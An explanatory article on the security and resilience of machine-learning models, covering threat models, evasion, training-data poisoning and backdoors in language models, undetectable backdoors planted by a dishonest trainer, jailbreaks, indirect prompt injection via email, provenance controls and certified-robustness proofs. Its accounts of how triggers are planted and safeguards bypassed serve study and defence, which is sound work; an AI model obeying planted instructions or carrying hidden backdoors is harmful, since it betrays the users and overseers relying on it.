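# Resilience and security of machine-learning models under attack and unexpected use

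## What resilience and security mean for a learned model

Machine-learning models filter spam, compare faces with identity documents, help decide who gets a loan, and write software. Researchers in resilience and security study how to keep such a model working, or make it fail safely and recover, when someone attacks it, conditions around it change, or people use it in ways its makers did not intend. By 2004, researchers had already shown that a spammer could alter a message so that a simple learned filter let it through, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Much of the field's vocabulary comes from NIST, which writes technical standards and guidance.

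### How a model comes by its behaviour

A programmer who wants to block spam can write rules, such as one that rejects any message containing a certain phrase. When a rule fails, the programmer can find the line of code and change it. But for many tasks, such as recognizing a stop sign from the pixels of a photograph, nobody knows how to write the rules.

Machine learning puts examples in place of the rules. An engineer collects inputs x₁ to xₙ (photographs, say), each with its correct answer or label, y₁ to yₙ. The engineer also picks a flexible mathematical function f with a large number of adjustable values, the parameters, written θ. Training is then a search for parameters that make this average small:

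(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss L measures how wrong the function's answer is on one example. A typical training procedure computes the loss, adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. The trained model is the function with its final parameters. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are first trained the same way, with stretches of text as the inputs and the next word (or piece of a word) as the label. Further training then shapes how they respond to people.

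The formula contains only the training examples. Engineers hope that the pattern will carry over to new inputs, and they check this on examples they held back, but those usually come from the same collection. When the model errs, there is also no line of code to correct. Engineers usually have to train it further, which can disturb answers that were right before, or place a separate check around it. Anyone who can influence the training examples can also change how the model behaves. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), the first draft of NIST's catalogue, reports that learning from data brings additional security problems in training and testing, compared with building systems from explicit knowledge. Existing security frameworks still cannot fully deal with attacks of this sort, according to NIST's *AI Research* page, last updated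 in August 2026.

### Robustness, resilience and security

The definitions come from NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", a phrase NIST takes from an international standard. Those circumstances include uses that nobody anticipated. NIST adds that in an unexpected setting, the system should also behave in ways that keep potential harm to people low. Researchers who study attacks often use the word more narrowly to mean, as Vassilev and colleagues note, the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy.

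Security means protecting a system against unauthorised access and use, so that secrets stay secret (confidentiality), nobody tampers with the system or its data (integrity), and the service is there when people need it (availability).

NIST describes resilience in two ways. In the first, a system is resilient if it withstands "unexpected adverse events" or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or if it keeps its functions through change and degrades "safely and gracefully" where it must. The second description concerns recovery and defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". NIST also writes that security includes resilience and adds measures to avoid, repel, respond to and recover from attacks. This cannot be quite right logically, because a model may need resilience against changes in the weather or in customers' habits, which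 involve no attacker.

Three imaginary systems show how much hangs on the wording.

Suppose a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) has not yet erred under attack, but nobody could repair it if it did, perhaps because the training data are gone and the model sits on a sealed chip. The classifier is robust, and it is resilient in the sense that it withstands attacks, but not in the sense that it can return to normal after a failure. Nobody could tell this from its clean record. How much the flaw matters depends on the chance of a first failure, which people can seldom estimate with confidence for a learned model.

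An online service that attackers fool several times a week but engineers restore within minutes has poor robustness and excellent recovery. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm done in those minutes, which is slight if a spam filter lets some junk through. Recovery can restore availability and often integrity, but it cannot make leaked information confidential again, so restoring a model that has disclosed a patient's medical record does nothing for the patient.

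Misuse is the hardest case to judge. A chatbot that helps a user draft a fraud may answer accurately and promptly and leak nothing, so its confidentiality, integrity, availability and performance are all intact. Any judgment that it has failed must rest on other parts of NIST's text: the requirement that robust systems limit harm in unexpected settings, the reference to "unauthorized" use, and the statement that resilience covers abuse and misuse of the model as well as the origin of the data. All three depend on somebody having decided which uses are acceptable. The same chatbot answer could help a fraudster or train a bank's fraud team, so inspecting the model alone cannot settle whether it has failed.

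Resilience in the full sense means withstanding unexpected conditions, degrading safely when that fails, and returning to normal afterward. People who report that a model is resilient have usually measured only one of these abilities.

### Threat models

A defence that stops one attacker may not stop another who has more skill or knowledge. Security engineers therefore write down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A defence is strong or weak only relative to a threat model.

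Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the kind of failure the attacker wants to cause. In an availability breakdown, other users can no longer get timely and reliable service. In an integrity violation, the model performs badly at its intended task and gives the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative models, which produce text, images or code, they add misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the protections developers put in place against harmful uses.

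An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and read the replies. An attacker who controls training examples often cannot set their labels. For instance, anyone may be able to submit a suspicious file to a security company, but the company's own tools decide whether to label it malicious. For attacks that make small changes to inputs, researchers usually also set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the test allows.

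The remaining part is the attacker's knowledge. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals, including its architecture and parameters. NIST's strict definition also includes the training data. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Many real situations fall in between, and researchers call them grey-box. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters.

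Researchers often assume white-box access, even where it seems unlikely because a company keeps the model on its own servers, to test how a defence fares against the worst case. Secrecy also protects a model less than one might expect. Some services return a confidence score with each answer, and an attacker can use the scores to estimate which changes to an input bring the model closer to an error. Even if a service returns only the final label, attackers have methods to search along the boundary between two answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop a white-box attack on it, and try the result on the real target. Such attacks often transfer, apparently because different models trained for the same task have similar boundaries.

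A complete threat model can be short. For example, an attacker wants a car to misread a stop sign, can put stickers on the sign but cannot touch the car, and has a copy of the sign-reading model. If the attacker has no copy, or can also contribute training photographs, the problem is different and results from tests under the original threat model may be useless.

### The main kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters the input and leaves the model unchanged. For an input x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a budget ε, such that f_θ(x + δ) ≠ y. The altered input is called an adversarial example. People often cannot see the change, and one proposed explanation for why it still fools the model is that models rely on image features that people do not perceive. A change can also be visible but look harmless. In one experiment in the NIST catalogue, researchers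 put black and white stickers on road signs, and a sign-recognition model misread the signs.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training examples so that training produces bad parameters. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam full of long runs of words found in ordinary mail. A filter trained on those messages learned to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail, until it was of little use. Damage that broad shows up in routine accuracy figures, but a backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The model then behaves normally except on images with the patch, which it assigns to the chosen class. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control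 over both the training data and the later inputs.

Privacy attacks use a model's answers to infer information its owner wanted to keep private. In membership inference, an attacker determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis. Other attacks reconstruct the training data or extract details of the model. Encryption during training does not prevent these attacks, because they use the answers of the finished model.

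A model can be misused without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. A user who wants something the developer has prohibited looks for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. In one jailbreak described in the NIST catalogue, a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden term but complied when the user drew the term as a picture made of keyboard characters.

In prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by planting instructions in a web page, document or email, which the model follows when it reads the content on the user's behalf. For example, an assistant summarising a person's inbox might open an email containing instructions to forward the latest invoices to a stranger, and do so. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that a user types directly.

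These five categories overlap, so one incident can easily fit two of them. Evasion and poisoning are methods, privacy compromise and misuse are aims, and prompt injection can serve several aims (the catalogue lists it under availability, integrity and privacy). The catalogue also leaves out conventional break-ins to the computers a model runs on and failures that no attacker caused, so it covers only part of what resilience means. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions such as browsing the web or running commands. The draft, open for comment until 18 December, also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

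### What European law asks

The European Union has written several of these ideas into law. Article 15 of its AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include some used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Under the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and makers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. They must also resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers have to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

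According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which compares the Act's terms with machine-learning research, both robustness and cybersecurity in this sense require resilience against disruptions of performance. That reading fits the first two imaginary systems better than the third, because a model that helps a criminal effectively has not had its performance disrupted. Article 15 of the Act sets no numerical threshold and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

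None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

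### Kinds of evidence about defences

To meet such a requirement, a maker must show that a defence works. Cryptographers can prove some of their schemes secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparably strong proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and that developers have adopted many defences because they appear to work in practice. They also describe a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

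How a defence was tested matters as much as its score. A filter that stops every attack in a fixed collection has passed a static test, but this is little evidence that it would stop an adaptive attack, which someone designs after studying that particular filter. A proof may cover every change up to a certain size but not slightly larger ones.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
| --- | --- |
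| Proof | Can any change within a stated budget alter the output on this input? Are there guarantees that no defence can give? |
| Benchmark | How do models or defences compare on the same fixed set of attacks or changed conditions? |
| Test by an informed attacker | Does the defence still hold when the attacker knows how it works and adapts to it? |
| Red-teaming (authorised people trying to break a system) | Can skilled people get past the safeguards of the whole system, and with how much effort? |
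| Field observation | What do attackers and changing conditions do to systems in real use? |
| Case report | How did one failure unfold, who noticed it, and what did recovery take? |

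## What data provenance protects and what it leaves open

According to NIST, resilience "goes beyond the provenance of the data" and includes unexpected or adversarial use, abuse and misuse of the model or data. NIST does not define provenance there. Later, under transparency, it says that maintaining the provenance of training data can help with transparency and accountability.

Provenance might mean only the documented origin and handling of training data. It might also cover data the model processes in use, such as a record of who wrote an instruction that an assistant finds in an email. Or NIST may have meant data security as a whole, as a reminder that protecting the data is only part of the work. The text best supports the first, narrowest reading, which is also the easiest to examine because one can imagine a model whose training data has a flawless record and ask what could still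 go wrong.

### What the controls do

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) set out the usual controls in guidance it wrote with American, British and New Zealand agencies. An organisation records where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterward. It keeps the record in a ledger that accepts additions but no alterations, so nobody can change earlier entries unnoticed. It stores a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the file does. People who revise the data sign their version with a secret key, so others can check who made the change. The organisation also limits who can access the data.

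These controls work well against split-view poisoning. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later. An attacker can buy expired domains on the list and put new pictures at the old addresses. The Centre estimates that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and $60 for one dataset. If the curator published a hash of each original picture, the downloader can compare it with the hash of the downloaded picture and discard any that don't match.

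Hashes do much less against frontrunning. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before one is taken, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the damage. The Centre cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The poisoned snapshot still matches its hash, because the edits were made before the hash was computed. One remedy is to take snapshots at random times.

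A matching hash is evidence that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash, and a valid signature is evidence of who vouched for it. Neither is evidence that the content was harmless to begin with. The certificates that the Centre wants dataset suppliers to provide have a similar gap, since they cover only known compromised data. Good records also help with recovery after an attack, because engineers can use them to trace the bad material to its source, remove it and retrain the model.

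### How little poison is enough

Training sets for language models hold hundreds of millions of documents or more, and nobody can vouch for each one. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of them, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

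The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and trained three models for each set-up, 72 in all.

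A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how improbable each token is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant the text was visibly damaged.

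The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attack had required 0.1% of the tokens, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

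The result has limits. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safeguards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training given to commercial models, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model.

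Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This holds only if the defender has kept the data and knows what to look for. The study also shows that a developer cannot rely on the volume of its data to dilute a few hundred bad pages, so a source that supplies a tiny part of the data may deserve as much scrutiny as a large one.

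### A model with perfect records

Suppose a company builds a model that compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph, using training data that nobody has poisoned. The company took every training picture itself, with consent, checked each label twice, and hashed, signed and locked away the whole collection.

A traveller can still wear glasses with a printed pattern that makes the model match him to somebody else. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such a trick can exploit something correct in the data rather than a flaw.

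They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as how furry an image is. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly* useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

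Some features predict the label well in untouched data, but a tiny change to the input reverses their correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, so the model uses these too.

The evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made barely visible changes to a picture of a dog, for example, until an existing model classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new model on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

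| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs |
| --- | --- |
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, each class always moved to the same other class | 43.7% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most informative, because everything a person can see in those pictures trained the model toward the wrong answer. Its correct answers must have come from the nearly invisible changes. So the fragile patterns are real regularities of the world that the photographs record, and an auditor checking the company's files would find nothing wrong.

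Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that this does not explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a model from different random starting points and looked for altered images that fooled one copy but not the others. They call these images bugs, meaning that they exploit blind spots in one particular set of parameters. Bugs are also brittle. When the researchers flipped, cropped or slightly rotated them, the attacked model returned to the right answer about 86% of the time, compared with less than 5% for images from a standard attack. Data records don't help here either, because the blind spot arises in a single training run and another run on the same data may not have it.

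Removing the fragile patterns from the company's pictures is another option, though it has given limited robustness in experiments. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt images from only those features that a robust model used, and ordinary training on the result gave some robustness. But the rebuilt images still contained fragile features, and a model trained on them was 2.0% accurate when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fairly strong attack, which could shift pixel values by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. Under the same attack, accuracy was 61.6% for a model that had undergone adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model throughout training and teach it the right answers.

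The passport model can also fail without an attacker. If the company took its pictures in well-lit booths and an airport installs the model at a gate with low evening sun, the model may make many more mistakes there. Provenance records help somewhat, because someone who thinks to check them can see that they list no pictures taken against the light.

The model can also be misused. A stalker could run it on street photographs to identify strangers, perhaps very accurately. The consent forms may forbid this, but they do not stop anyone who has a copy of the model.

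### What the choice of data can do

Training data still affect resilience. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed test pictures in six ways, including colour shifts, geometric masks and artistic renderings, and counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified a picture it had previously classified correctly. The attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

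However, larger models are usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the effects of model size and data quantity, ten times as much data improved results by only 0.46 points. Data quality seemed to matter more. The best model, the largest in the DINOv2 family, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of attacks. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well.

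That is suggestive but not conclusive, because the models also differed in design and training method. The changes to the pictures were fixed in advance, and nobody used a model's internals to search for its weak points, so the figures may be a poor guide to how the models would handle a determined attacker. Zimmerli and colleagues list the lack of standard dataset documentation among the limits of their study, which is a small argument for provenance records.

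The evidence is stronger that leaving material out of the training data can prevent some misuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studies open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, and attackers can undo them with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text on potentially dangerous biology before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, a classifier reviewed part of the flagged text and restored what looked harmless.

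The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects and about as well as before on everything else. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little. They expect good data to be harder to get, and note that the collection and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

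A filtered model still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

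Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Training on unfiltered data took only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the performance of their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the models were small and the results may not hold for weapons research.

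These successes are consistent with NIST's distinction. Most of the biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues removed were genuine and came from respectable sources, so a provenance check alone would have let them in. The team protected the models by judging what the papers contained and what people might do with it. Provenance records can help a developer apply such a judgment and prove it later, but they cannot supply the judgment itself.

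### When the trainer is dishonest

So far, this section has assumed that the people training the model are honest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few insignificant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this as a service. The bank would like to be able to tell whether the model has such a backdoor by examining it.

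In one version of the attack, the firm builds a digital signature check into the model alongside the real classifier. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. When the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's decision. Only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could query the model for years without finding an input on which it differs from a model without the check. A person who read the parameters might notice the check, but still could not forge a signature.

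The other version is hard to detect even with a full inspection of the network. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The firm uses exactly the data and algorithm that the bank prescribed and tampers only with the random numbers. They look ordinary but share a hidden pattern, so adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every first-layer feature, which reverses the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling this network from one that hasn't been tampered with is at least as hard as some problems about high-dimensional grids of points, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

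The firm could plant this backdoor even if the bank's data had perfect provenance, and neither accuracy tests nor any feasible study of the parameters would reveal it. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and nobody has shown that the hidden pattern would survive in networks where training goes on to adjust every layer. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can also steal the key by subtracting one from the other. Still, a buyer who wants to rule out such a backdoor needs evidence about how the firm made the model, including where the random numbers came from.

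The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed procedure. This is expensive, and harder to arrange if the bank is also paying for the firm's expertise in choosing the procedure. The bank could also add random noise to each application and average the model's answers. This masks a small trigger, but a firm that knows the amount of noise can design a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Whether this works depends on the mathematical structure of the correct answers, which the firm does not control.

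An outsider who can only poison training data is in a weaker position than the dishonest firm. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot plant a backdoor with this kind of secrecy through the labels of poisoned examples alone. If training can teach a model the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn that rule the same way. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. However, the defender needs a representative set of triggered inputs, which the model's parameters do not provide. Kaneko writes that in practice such examples come from red-teaming or from the investigation after an attack.

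## Proofs of what robustness can and cannot be achieved

When an attack on a model fails, a better attack might still succeed. For some models, researchers can rule this out by proving that no change to the input, up to a certain size, alters the model's answer. Other proofs show limits on what any model, training method or filter can achieve. All these proofs rest on assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about how well those assumptions fit real models and data.

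### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Suppose a test set has n inputs x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and f(x) is the label the model gives to x. Ordinary accuracy is the share of inputs with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share for which

f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the size of the change, which researchers measure in several ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A budget of 0.5 therefore allows very different changes under the two measures.

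Computing robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every network. Many researchers instead use methods that sometimes give no verdict but never give a false guarantee. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which such a method proves that no change within the budget alters the label. Attacks err in the other direction, because they can miss errors that exist. The true value therefore lies between the two:

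certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a particular attack

### Randomised smoothing

The most widely applicable certificate comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It works for any classifier f, however large, because it uses only f's answers. To classify an input x, one adds random noise to x many times, asks f for a label each time and takes the most common label. This vote defines a new, "smoothed" classifier g:

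g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is largest, with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value receives its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning class, A, to a noisy copy of x, and let pB be the same probability for the runner-up, B. When an attacker moves x by δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ too. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the probability of A cannot suddenly fall to zero.

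To find out how many votes A can lose, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that gives A with probability pA around x. The one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so only the distance along δ matters. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28. The worst boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x, and the attacker's move brings the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖. Hence, after the move,

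probability of A ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

probability of B ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ)

A still wins if the first expression is larger than the second. Since Φ always increases, this happens when Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) > 2‖δ‖/σ. So no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter g's answer. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

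If σ = 0.5, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and f gives A to 90% of the noisy copies and B to 10%, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker limited to a change of size R could change one pixel value by 163 steps on the usual 255-step scale, or 1,000 values by 5 steps each. In a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, the attacker could not change every value by half a step.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from votes. They used a small number of votes to guess A and a larger number to find a lower bound on pA that holds with a chosen confidence, then set pB to 1 minus that bound. Estimating pA this way limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all n votes agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n). For 1,000 votes that is 0.9931, and with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 0.5 × 2.46, or about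 1.23, even if f would give A to every input. With 100,000 votes, the limit rises only to about 1.91, and certifying a single photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds.

More noise allows larger radii, but it also hides what is in the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results with the noise level that worked best for each radius:

| Noise σ | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
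| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Later work has improved on this, mostly by changing the noise or the calculation. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) drops the rule that every input gets the same noise level. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the voting with a calculation that treats the model as linear near the input. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at almost ten times the speed. One earlier method in its comparison certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures when the absolute changes to all pixel values added up to at most 0.5, and 29.2% when the limit was 3. The certified changes remain small. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for instance, measures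 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes up to its radius, measured in one way. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes a large share of its pixel values, so the ℓ2 size of the change can be far above the radius even though a person hardly sees a difference.

The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct, only that it stays the same. If g labels a picture of a wolf as a dog with a radius of 0.64, then it provably labels every picture within that distance as a dog too. Researchers can leave such cases out of certified accuracy because they have the correct labels, but someone using the model usually doesn't.

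Cohen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can stop g from answering. To be safe, g gives no answer when the vote is close, and an attacker can make it close on purpose while staying just inside the radius. Missing answers could be acceptable in a photo-sorting service, but they are a failure of availability in a system that must always answer.

A certificate tends to understate what the classifier can withstand within the certified radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a model that detects attacks in network traffic, and tests it with altered inputs prepared on a different model. In one setting, the classifier remained correct under attack on 91.4% of the examples it had originally got right, while certified accuracy was 67.5%. Part of the difference arises because certified accuracy also counts errors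 made without any attack as failures. The study used only 200 votes per example, which keeps certificates small, and an attack aimed at the smoothed model might have done more damage.

### Bounds that pass through the network

Other methods, which use no noise or votes, calculate the range of values that each unit could take under attack. They start from the ranges of the inputs and work layer by layer to the output. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The final step gives a lower limit on the correct class's score minus each other class's score. CROWN-IBP, the version that *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses, certifies an example only if all these limits are above zero.

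These certificates hold with certainty and apply to the network itself, so it doesn't have to run thousands of times per answer. But the computed ranges are often too wide. If a and b in the example always rise and fall together, because both depend on the same pixel, the true range is only 0.7 to 0.9. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer until the method can certify nothing, unless engineers train the network to keep the ranges narrow. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found no method of this kind that had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

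### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In the ImageNet results above, larger certified radii came with lower accuracy on untouched pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can avoid such a cost. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1, with equal chance, and the problem has three premises:

1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and is its opposite otherwise.
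2. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost worthless. But if d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, averaging them shrinks the noise to 0.01, and the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time.
3. The attacker may change every feature by 2η, here 0.06. That is tiny beside the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, but it makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class.

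A classifier that averages the weak features falls from above 99% accuracy to below 1% under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that nothing in between escapes the exchange. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most e, then

robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × e

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

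The factor arises because the attacker makes inputs from one class look like unattacked inputs from the other. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong class, while the strong feature points to the right one 95% of the time. Without an attack, the strong and weak features also disagree 5% of the time, but then the weak features are right. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart, even with more training data, so any answer that raises its accuracy under attack lowers its accuracy without one, at a rate of 95 to 5.

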